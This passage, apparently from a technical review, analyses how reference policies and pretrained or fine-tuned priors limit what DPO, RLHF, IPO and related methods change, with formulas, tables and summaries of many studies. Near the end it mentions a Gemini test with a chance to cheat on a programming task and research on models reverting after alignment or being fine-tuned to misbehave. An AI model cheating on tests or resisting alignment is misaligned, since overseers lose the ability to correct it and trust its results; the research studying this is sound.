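Dymetman describes one way training can do this. The optimum may be a distribution that the model can't represent, and at low β the optimiser then favours whichever policy the model can represent that is right most often. In a toy example, a model writes sequences of three symbols and is right if the first and last match, but it chooses each symbol based only on the one before. It can't learn the rule in general, but it can memorise a correct sequence. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and at β = 0.1 the trained model wrote one of them 97% of the time. Other policies that the model could represent came much closer to the optimal distribution, but the objective never selected them. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for large models, not a theorem.

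GX-Chen and colleagues' alternative is to change the reward so that the optimum gives all good responses the same probability. The designers set a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as good. Of the responses above it, the one that the reference policy makes most probable becomes the anchor, $z$. Every other response $y$ above the threshold gets the reward

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

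Good responses that were less probable under the reference policy get a larger bonus. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every good response ends up exactly as probable as the anchor. This method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes only a few lines of code.

In the number task, many of the runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still got the format right. The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B with MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model that wasn't used in its training, compared with 1.28 to 1.32 for two standard methods. The number of meaningfully different answers rose from about 3.9 to 4.1, within the margin of error, and one of the other two measures of diversity fell slightly. The forward-KL version did better, with a score of 1.60 and 4.6 different answers. In two drug-discovery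 tasks, where the aim is to find as many different promising molecules as possible, MARA found about 4% more at the lower quality threshold and 11% to 12% more at the higher one, though the 11% gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

MARA also discards information about people's preferences. If responses A and B both pass the threshold, the optimal policy makes them equally probable whether 70% or 95% of people prefer B. MARA is therefore better suited to tasks where any correct answer is acceptable than to tasks where the degree of preference matters.

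### Several reference models

Designers could instead try to balance the reference policy by using more than one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum when the penalty is a weighted average of the KL divergences from several models. It has the same form as before, except that the single reference policy becomes a geometric mean:

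$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The combined reference gap is then the weighted average of the individual gaps. If one model favours A nine to one and another favours B nine to one, equal weights cancel the leanings completely.

Under the geometric mean, a very low probability from one model can nearly rule out a response. Suppose one model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, but another gives B a probability of one in a million. With equal weights, the combined reference makes A about 1,000 times more probable than B. If the second model gave B a probability of zero, the combined probability would also be zero, and no reward could raise it. Forward KL uses an ordinary average instead, which would give B a probability of about 25% in either case. The paper recommends combining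 models for diversity, but this result suggests that adding a reference model under the usual penalty can also narrow the range of what the assistant will say.

The paper contains no experiments, and cancellation works only if the models are biased in different directions, which models trained on similar text may not be. Zou and Liu found that when language models supplied priors for ordinary regression, the errors of models from different companies were almost perfectly correlated.

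### When the comparisons come from somewhere else

The formula for the optimum takes the reward as given, but the reward depends on which responses people compared. Developers often train on public comparisons between responses that other models wrote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how badly this can turn out when people's preferences differ. Its measure, distortion, is the best average benefit to users that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit that the trained policy achieves. In the worst case, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with κ.

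The proof uses three responses. The reference policy gives *a* and *b* about half the probability each and almost none to *c*. The limit on KL divergence is log 2, which is just enough to move all the probability onto *a* or *b*. Users would benefit far more from *a*, but *b* has the higher fitted reward, so RLHF moves the probability onto *b*.

The fitted reward can be badly wrong. Suppose labellers compare *a* and *b* only with *c*, a response the assistant was never going to write, and never with each other. Sixty percent strongly prefer *a* to *c*, and 90% slightly prefer *b* to *c*. The votes don't record how strong these preferences are, so *b* gets a reward of 2.2 and *a* gets 0.4. If the 60% who like *a* also prefer it to *b*, direct comparisons would have put *a* ahead. But if the reference policy is equally likely to write *a* and *b*, and β is 0.1, the assistant will write *b*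 practically every time.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, attribute the exponential growth to this mismatch rather than to RLHF itself. They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the log of the ratio of a response's frequency in the comparisons to its probability under the reference policy. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

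DPO's result can depend on which comparisons are collected, even when a single reward describes everyone's preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, unlimited data and a policy too simple to represent the true reward. DPO can improve the policy, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on how often each pair appears in the data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would improve the policy whatever those frequencies were.

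These results favour collecting comparisons on responses that the reference policy writes, but people will then rarely judge anything it seldom produces. If it writes a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 responses, only about one random pair in 500 will compare that kind with another. Feedback is therefore scarcest where the reference gap is widest. Developers who want to change a rare behaviour may have to collect comparisons on it deliberately and accept some mismatch.

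## Why preference training seldom reverses the reference model's rankings

The formula for the optimum assumes a perfect optimiser, but developers stop training long before a model reaches that optimum. If the reference policy makes a rejected response more probable than the preferred one, the trained model usually does too. The reason is clearest in DPO, because its loss directly includes the reference policy's probabilities.

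### How the reference gap enters the loss

The DPO loss for one comparison contains four probabilities. Grouping them by model gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m + c)\big), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}$$

Training changes only the margin $m$, which is how strongly the current model favours the chosen response. The reference gap $c$ is fixed for each pair. Training normally starts from the reference policy, where $m = -c$. The two terms then cancel, so every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.693, even one that the reference policy ranks wrongly by 50 nats.

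The loss falls whenever $m$ rises, but the model ranks the pair correctly only once $m$ reaches zero. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state this as their Theorem 4.1. The chosen response is at least as probable as the rejected one if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The table gives the required loss at β = 0.1. The strength of the training signal on $m$ is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(m+c))$, so it weakens as the loss falls. The last column assumes, unrealistically, that the model trains on each pair separately with a constant step size.

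| Reference gap | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Training signal left at that loss | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 76% of its starting strength | 1 unit |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 24% | 7 units |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 1.3% | 130 units |

A gap ten times as wide therefore takes about 130 times as much training to close. The training signal fades while the model still ranks the pair wrongly, which Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction.

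*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference gap as an offset that pushes a misranked pair towards the flat part of the loss, where gradients are small. This happens only once training is under way, because every pair starts with the same training signal. A smaller β keeps the signal strong for longer. At β = 0.01, reversing a 50-nat gap requires the loss to fall only to 0.474, but the model still has to move its margin by the full 50 nats.

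The theorem is a rearrangement of the loss, so it doesn't show whether real training runs get this far.

### How many rankings training corrected

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between chatbot responses. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, ran DPO, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the models had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs they initially misranked. The models had trained on these pairs, so a failure to generalise doesn't explain the result. The training loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs the models already ranked correctly.

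Chen and colleagues also tested models that other developers had released, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. Most had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. They could compare two of the models before and after DPO, which raised ranking accuracy on the AlpacaFarm comparisons from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tulu 2. These low scores don't necessarily mean that priors overrode the feedback, since the developers may not have trained on the preferences in the test.

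Some scores fall below 50%, the level expected by chance, in large part because people often choose the longer response, which usually has a lower total probability. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the two DPO models scored 53% to 54% on AlpacaFarm.

Some of these rankings mean little. In one of the hardest pairs for Pythia, the chosen response was a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service, and the rejected one was "You're welcome." The reference gap was 458 nats. To rank this pair correctly, a model would have to make that exact paragraph more probable than a stock phrase, which no useful assistant needs to do. But DPO also moved the pair in the wrong direction, raising its loss from 0.693 at the start of training to an average of 3.05 afterward.

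### How much better a perfect optimiser would do

Even perfect training would leave some pairs misranked, because the preference in those pairs isn't strong enough to meet the agreement threshold from the previous section. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated an idealised ranking accuracy, which is the score of a model that optimises DPO or RLHF perfectly on the true shares of votes. They used AlpacaFarm because it has four human votes per pair. Real models scored 19 to 59 percentage points below the median idealised accuracy.

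The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The median is over five values of β from 0.01 to 10, because Chen and colleagues didn't know which values some developers had used. They also treated a 4–0 vote as 99.9% agreement, though four votes are too few to support such a precise figure. At β = 0.1, 99.9% agreement is enough to overcome a gap of 69 nats. With a uniform prior on the share of people who prefer a response, a 4–0 vote implies an expected share of 83%, which at the same β is enough to overcome only 16 nats.

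Some of the idealised scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even 99.9% agreement can reverse a ranking only if the gap is less than about 0.7 nats, so a perfect optimiser should leave most rankings of long responses unchanged. Yet Tulu 2, whose reference model ranked only 42% of pairs correctly, has a lowest idealised score of 91% without the length adjustment. The finding that DPO corrected few rankings doesn't depend on these calculations.

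### When a single label removes the penalty

The problem with a 4–0 vote arises whenever all the labels on a pair agree. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) identified this as the opposite failure, in which feedback overrides the prior completely. The best-fitting reward difference is infinite and stays infinite after division by the KL coefficient β, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, however large β is.

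Raters can all agree on a label even when people in general are divided. If 80% of people prefer response A, three randomly chosen raters will all pick it 51% of the time. With one rater, every label is unanimous, and Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only one combined label per pair.

In a small simulation, Azar and colleagues compared each pair of three responses once. One response won both its comparisons, and DPO drove its probability to 1 at every β they tried. They argue that RLHF is less vulnerable because the rewards from its separate reward model stay finite, especially when developers regularise it, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy.

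This is consistent with the experiments in which DPO corrected almost nothing, because both results follow from the same loss. With a single label per pair, the loss can always fall further, so with unlimited training $m$ would eventually overcome any reference gap, but a short run closes only the small gaps. How much the reference policy counts therefore depends on both β and when developers stop training.

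Conflicting labels on similar pairs can also limit the change in margin. If a model treats a group of pairs alike and 70% of their labels favour one kind of response, the shared change in margin settles at the same 8.5 nats as in RLHF (at β = 0.1). To close a wider gap, the model has to memorise individual pairs. This may be why Chen and colleagues saw large gains in ranking accuracy only long after the models had begun to overfit.

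Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives each comparison a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m + c - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Under IPO, the training target for a single label is to shift the model's margin by exactly $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. This makes β effective again, but it also limits how far people's choices can move the model from the reference. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$, the trained model still misranks the pair when the IPO loss is zero. At β = 0.1, perfect training would only reduce a 20-nat gap to 15 nats. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the best policy under IPO also depends on which policy supplied the responses for comparison.

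Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses, and results with language models were less encouraging. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on HH-RLHF with either DPO or IPO made models significantly worse at commonsense and mathematics questions, which had little to do with the comparisons. Both losses include only the responses that people compared, so neither directly limits how much the model changes on other text.

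### Better rankings don't always mean better responses

If the reference gap prevents corrections, developers could reduce its influence. Chen and colleagues tried this by multiplying $c$ by a factor $\gamma$ in the DPO loss. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, while $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference policy. Without the reference policy, a pair with a 20-nat gap starts with a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.693 (at β = 0.1), so it gets a stronger training signal until the model ranks it correctly.

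One experiment trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$, the weight on the reference term, from 0 to 2. Lowering $\gamma$ raised ranking accuracy. The experiment also measured win rate, which is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's responses to another model's. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The same thing happened during an ordinary DPO run, even though the loss on held-out data was still improving.

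Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability a model learns in pretraining. The reference term seems to protect that ability, but it also preserves the reference policy's mistakes. Ranking accuracy therefore can't serve as a measure of quality, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as one.

Zhang and Ranganath, who co-wrote the paper, later gave a theoretical reason in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets their conditions for respecting both people's preferences and how often a model writes each response. Ranking accuracy doesn't, because it counts pairs of responses that the model may almost never write. They also prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, and suggest choosing among saved versions of a DPO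 model by win rate.

Optimising win rate directly isn't an easy fix. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that do this performed worse than the theory predicts because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted the results better than the choice of objective did. *AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy to study training, because it is easier to track than win rate, but treats it as a guide to performance only within a certain range of KL divergence.

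### What DPO's accuracy measures

The DPO loss rewards improvement relative to the reference policy rather than a correct ranking. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding measure contextual preference accuracy. A pair counts as correct if training has made the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy makes the rejected response nine times as probable as the chosen one and training reduces that to four times, the pair counts as correct, even though the model still favours the response that people rejected.

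Wills and colleagues show that if the DPO loss is within 0.005 of its lowest possible value, contextual preference accuracy is within 10 percentage points of its maximum. But a pair can count as correct by this measure even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

Developers often see this relative accuracy during training. The sample DPO code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a "pair accuracy" that compares each response's change from the reference policy, so it could reach 100% without the model correcting any rankings.

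Wills and colleagues also identify an error that a larger model can't remove. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires that 78% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 65%, no set of scores fits all three percentages. This raises the lowest loss DPO can reach, but scores could still rank A, B and C correctly.

### Changes to the reference term since 2024

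Theorem 4.1 treats each pair separately, but changing one response's probability in a real model also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows with a three-response example that this can produce a wrong ranking even when the reference policy gives every response the same probability. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 3 and 1, and the model has only one adjustable parameter, which raises A's probability as it lowers B's. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, so DPO raises A's probability and thereby lowers that of B, the best response. The paper's fix, AuxDPO, adds adjustable terms to the loss so that the model's limitations distort the inferred rewards less. In the paper's language-model tests, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

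Yuan and colleagues instead change how the loss uses the reference gap. Their method, HyPO, sets $c$ to zero when the reference policy favours the rejected response and leaves it unchanged otherwise. On a misranked pair, the loss then falls to 0.693 exactly when the model corrects the ranking, so the training signal stays strong until that point. On Llama-3-8B, with the same starting model and settings, HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% and beat DPO in 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons.

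Unlike the most weakly anchored models in Chen and colleagues' experiment, HyPO improved both measures, possibly because it keeps the reference term on pairs where the reference policy agrees with the label. But it still misranked about 40% of pairs. GPT-4 also both labeled this dataset and judged the benchmark comparisons, so the higher win rate may partly reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences than to people's.

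The full version of HyPO did better still. With Mistral-7B, it won 32.8% of comparisons against GPT-4 after an adjustment for length, compared with 22.6% for DPO and 27.3% for SimPO, which has no reference policy. But the full version also uses a reference model that has already had preference training, and it requires an extra margin on every pair. In tests on Llama-3 models, removing these two additions eliminated about half of the gain over DPO. This suggests that improving the reference policy helped, in addition to limiting its influence.

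Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO can amplify labelling errors. If a rater picked a confident but wrong medical answer over a correct one that the reference policy favoured, DPO's training signal would weaken as the margin moved towards the rater's choice. HyPO would keep shifting probability towards the wrong answer until it became more probable than the correct one.

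## Values carried over from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Users ask about many subjects that preference data never cover. If an assistant keeps its pretrained or SFT model's leaning on such a subject, that leaning may not have overridden anything. In an override, the labels favour a different answer but the prior outweighs them. Feedback is uninformative on a question if people would have given much the same labels whatever they thought about it. Such feedback barely changes the log-odds, so the prior determines the answer.

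After training on thousands of labels, a model may keep a value from earlier training either because its prior outweighed the feedback or because the feedback didn't address that value. The two cases look alike from outside but need different remedies. The first needs more feedback or a weaker prior, and the second needs feedback on the subject the labels missed.

### The same prior under silent and contrary data

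Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, deliberately created both cases. In a stage known as midtraining, they trained a pretrained model, GLM-4.5-Air, on a further 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping business. One version was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. After some general instruction training, each version learned the dispatcher's job from 8,192 examples of choosing one of five ships for a route.

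In the silent version of these examples, the charter and the profit motive always favored the same ship. In the contrary version, the two motives conflicted in 164 of the examples, and the model answer went against what the documents had taught. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on new routes where the motives conflicted.

| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that follow the documents |
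|---|---|---|
| Charter | All silent | 90% |
| Charter | 164 contrary | 13% |
| Profit | All silent | 92% |
| Profit | 164 contrary | 46% |

Baines and colleagues stress that just 2% of the examples was enough to reverse the models' behaviour. But the other 98% carried no information about the motive, and the examples that did all pointed the same way. Exact Bayesian updating on those 164 examples should have left very little of either prior. The profit-trained model still chose profit 46% of the time, so on this reading its prior was unusually resistant to evidence.

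One of the two charter-trained models followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. In ordinary conversation, though, they knew the charter equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate, so asking the models about their values would not have revealed the change.

A prior may also not survive training even when the feedback doesn't contradict it. In another test on a Gemma model, Baines and colleagues replaced the example choices with reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct ship, again on routes where the charter and profit favoured the same ship. Charter documents had raised charter-following by 34% over a control model when training used example choices, but the difference was only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, and every version then leaned towards profit. The rewards couldn't have favoured profit over the charter, so the lean must have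 come from something else in the model or its training.

These models learned from demonstrations and from rewards for correct answers. Preference comparisons are a less direct signal, and they are usually used to train a reward model first.

### What reward models take from their base models

Christian and colleagues wanted to know whether the "Love" and "Freedom" example they reported, described earlier, was part of a pattern. A reward model can score any response, so researchers can have it score every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer and then rank the results. An earlier study by the same group did this for ten open reward models, and the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how their rankings differed.

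The 2026 paper tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. The models scored lists of value words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. Psychologists compiled the lists to measure two broad kinds of concern: agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

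The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing", and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing". The reversal matters because a model might rank a word highly for both prompts just because the word is common. On a second set of lists, the differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so they are weaker evidence about values. A re-analysis of the earlier full-vocabulary scores showed the same trends for agency and communion, though it used only two prompts.

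The effect is moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It is also relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3, respectively.

Model size confounds this comparison, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in the word probabilities of small Gemma and Llama models before any reward training, in both the instruction-tuned and purely pretrained versions.

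They also compared the language models through the formula for the RLHF optimum. If one model were the reference policy and another the result of tuning it, the log of the ratio of their probabilities for a response would give the reward that turned the first into the second, up to scale and a constant. That ratio can be huge for junk words that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

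$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y)+q(y)}{2}\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $p$ comes from the Gemma model and $q$ from the Llama model. They checked the method by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score picked out all ten. For "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the difference generally grew with model size.

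A developer who builds both the assistant and its reward model from the same model family may introduce the same leaning twice. Lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, reduces the relative influence of the reference policy's leaning but amplifies whatever the reward model inherited.

### How far more comparisons closed the gap

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would remove the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same comparisons and settings for both, so any remaining difference had to come from the base model. They trained on Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and on sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons drawn from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

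On Skywork, the gap between the models was widest at the start of training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. On Unified Feedback, larger sets of comparisons left smaller gaps, and Christian and colleagues estimate that removing the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

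The early plateau suggests that people's choices carried little information about agency and communion, rather than that the base model overrode them. With 16 comparisons per training step, the first third of the run covers about 51,000 comparisons, so the rankings settled before the models had seen the whole dataset once. If the remaining comparisons had carried much information about either trait, they should have continued to narrow the gap. However, a learning rate that fell during training could also produce a plateau, and the Unified Feedback results suggest that comparisons do carry some information.

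Christian and colleagues didn't measure which values the preferred responses expressed, so their experiment can't show whether the base model overrode the feedback. If two models learn from the same choices but rank "freedom" and "love" differently, the base model clearly affected the ranking. But it contradicted the feedback only if those choices implied a different ranking, and they may not have implied any.

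The figure of 100,000 shouldn't be taken as a general requirement. Every model trained for two passes over its data, so those with more comparisons also trained for longer. A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from Llama at 106,000 comparisons. On Skywork, the gap between Qwen and Llama didn't narrow and may have widened.

A large gap also remained between two public reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a regulariser that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved the base model's leanings too. These models differed from the others in several ways, so their result doesn't show that 630,000 ordinary comparisons would be too few to close the gap.

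The trained models were small, and their training curves come from a single prompt about the greatest thing ever. One-word answers are also an unusual test. Longer responses differ in accuracy, tone and detail, so a mild preference for words about freedom might rarely decide which one scores higher. The group's earlier study found similar patterns in high-scoring multi-word answers, but Christian and colleagues call that evidence preliminary.

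### Stances that supervised fine-tuning sets

Looking at models' whole answers shows more clearly what preference data leave unchanged. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested models during training with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

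One study fine-tuned four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families separately on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and chatbots, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated. Training Llama-3 3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

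The datasets' contents explain the difference. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the answers. A developer who chose WildChat for its realistic prompts would also have gotten GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid discussing immigration.

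Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with three methods: DPO, SimPO and PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. They conclude that this stage changed the models' stances little or not at all. This conclusion is a little too strong, since with UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27. DPO changed stances by at most 13 points on the three topics they tabulate.

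Bhatia and colleagues classified the preferred and rejected responses and found that most pairs expressed nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style. If both answers to a question about immigration are neutral, choosing the better-written one reveals nothing about the rater's view of immigration. The feedback therefore contained little information about stance on most of these topics, so the stability of the SFT stances doesn't show that they overrode it.

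### Comparisons that take a side

Bhatia and colleagues tested this with feedback that favoured one stance. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models with the supporting answers labelled as preferred and another set with the labels reversed. Their appendix lists the change in stance for each topic, and the table averages those changes over the 11 topics for models that had been through SFT on WildChat.

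| Model | Method | Rise in support when labels favour it | Rise in opposition when labels favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | DPO | 42 points | 49 points |
| Llama-3 3B | SimPO | 17 | 1 |
| Llama-3 3B | PPO | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 4B | DPO | 44 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | SimPO | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | PPO | −2 | 1 |

The DPO results confirm that UltraFeedback had little effect in large part because its paired answers disagreed too little. DPO barely changed the models when trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, but it changed them a lot when trained on fewer than a sixth as many comparisons in which the two answers disagreed.

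Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favours and moves only part of the way towards those it doesn't. Qwen's results fit this claim, since it moved about half as far towards opposition as towards support. Llama's results fit less well. On immigration, it moved 53 points towards support and 46 towards opposition, and on abortion it moved 90 points towards opposition, nearly a complete reversal. Bhatia and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference policy already favours the preferred response. But the DPO loss weights every pair equally at the start of training, so the reference policy can't make the signal stronger for some pairs through the loss until training is under way.

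The training settings suggest that something other than a prior kept PPO and SimPO from following clear feedback. Both ran at one-twentieth of DPO's learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, but the KL coefficient was only 0.05, at which a reward difference of 1 is enough to overcome a 20-nat gap in log-probability under the reference model. If the reward model had learned to prefer the labelled stance by even that much, the optimal policy would have adopted it almost every time, so PPO probably stopped far short of its optimum.

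SimPO's result is also hard to attribute to the reference policy, because SimPO's loss doesn't include one. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO stops learning from a pair once the preferred response leads by a set margin. But they also found that changing the margin made little difference. A low learning rate would explain that finding more easily.

When the labels favoured opposition, PPO raised opposition by an average of 36 points in models that had been through SFT on Alpaca, and DPO raised it by 27. These figures may be unreliable because the appendix prints identical changes in stance for the Llama and Qwen models, and at least one set is presumably a copying error. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a general rule that PPO preserves SFT stances.

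Bhatia and colleagues also write that a smaller β, the KL coefficient, keeps DPO closer to the reference policy, and they cite a test of several values as confirmation. The formula for the optimum implies the opposite, and so does their own description of PPO, in which a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. A short training run could obscure this relationship, because the gradient of the DPO loss includes β as a factor, so a smaller β can also mean smaller steps. Adam, which they used for SFT and PPO, rescales gradients and would remove most of that effect. Raising β is therefore the better default for keeping DPO close to the reference policy, unless a test on the developer's own model shows otherwise.

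### The same comparison on Gemini

The models in these experiments were small, and real assistants go through much more training after SFT. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether those later stages affect safety in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of each model only on Gemini's SFT data and compared the result with the production model.

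The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. The team also ran the SFT-only and production models on 50,000 real user prompts and used automated graders to look for unwanted behaviour. The two models were "remarkably similar" throughout, which the researchers hadn't expected. They now see SFT as a good stage at which to intervene on safety in Gemini. They caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. They also say that many of the problems the graders flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

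The result doesn't show that SFT values persisted despite contrary feedback, because the later stages may have included no feedback on these behaviours, or only feedback that agreed with what SFT had already taught. SFT data can also reflect earlier feedback, since developers often include answers from preference-trained models. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have had to add feedback that contradicted the SFT data, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

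### Do models revert to their pretrained behaviour?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, whatever developers teach them afterwards. It calls this tendency elasticity, which has two parts: pretrained models resist change, and fine-tuned models quickly revert when trained in the opposite direction.

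Their theory relies on the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. They treat training as compressing several datasets together and ask what happens when developers add a little new data. Under their assumptions, the model's fit to each existing dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathcal{D}_i}) \approx \text{constant}$$

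Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and the second factor is the increase in divergence between the model and that dataset. The paper compares this to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

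The theory treats all the data as one collection and doesn't account for the order of training. Under the theory, the 190 million tokens of shipping documents should have easily outweighed 164 later examples. Those examples had the advantage of matching the test's format, but coming last may also have helped them.

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by saving a model at three points during supervised fine-tuning. They trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training backwards, on an earlier version's answers, gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). This isn't strong evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict, and a model trained backwards is returning to a state it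 has already been in.

The rebound results are more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

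Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that rebound also works in the other direction. When they fine-tuned models to misbehave and then trained them on harmless answers, the misbehaviour mostly disappeared within a few steps. They explain rebound through the way SFT works. Each step raises the probability of the text in the training example and lowers the probability of alternatives, most of all those that the model currently favours. In the simplest version of their analysis, the push on the model's tendency to behave well is

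$$-\,p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_j b_j^2$$

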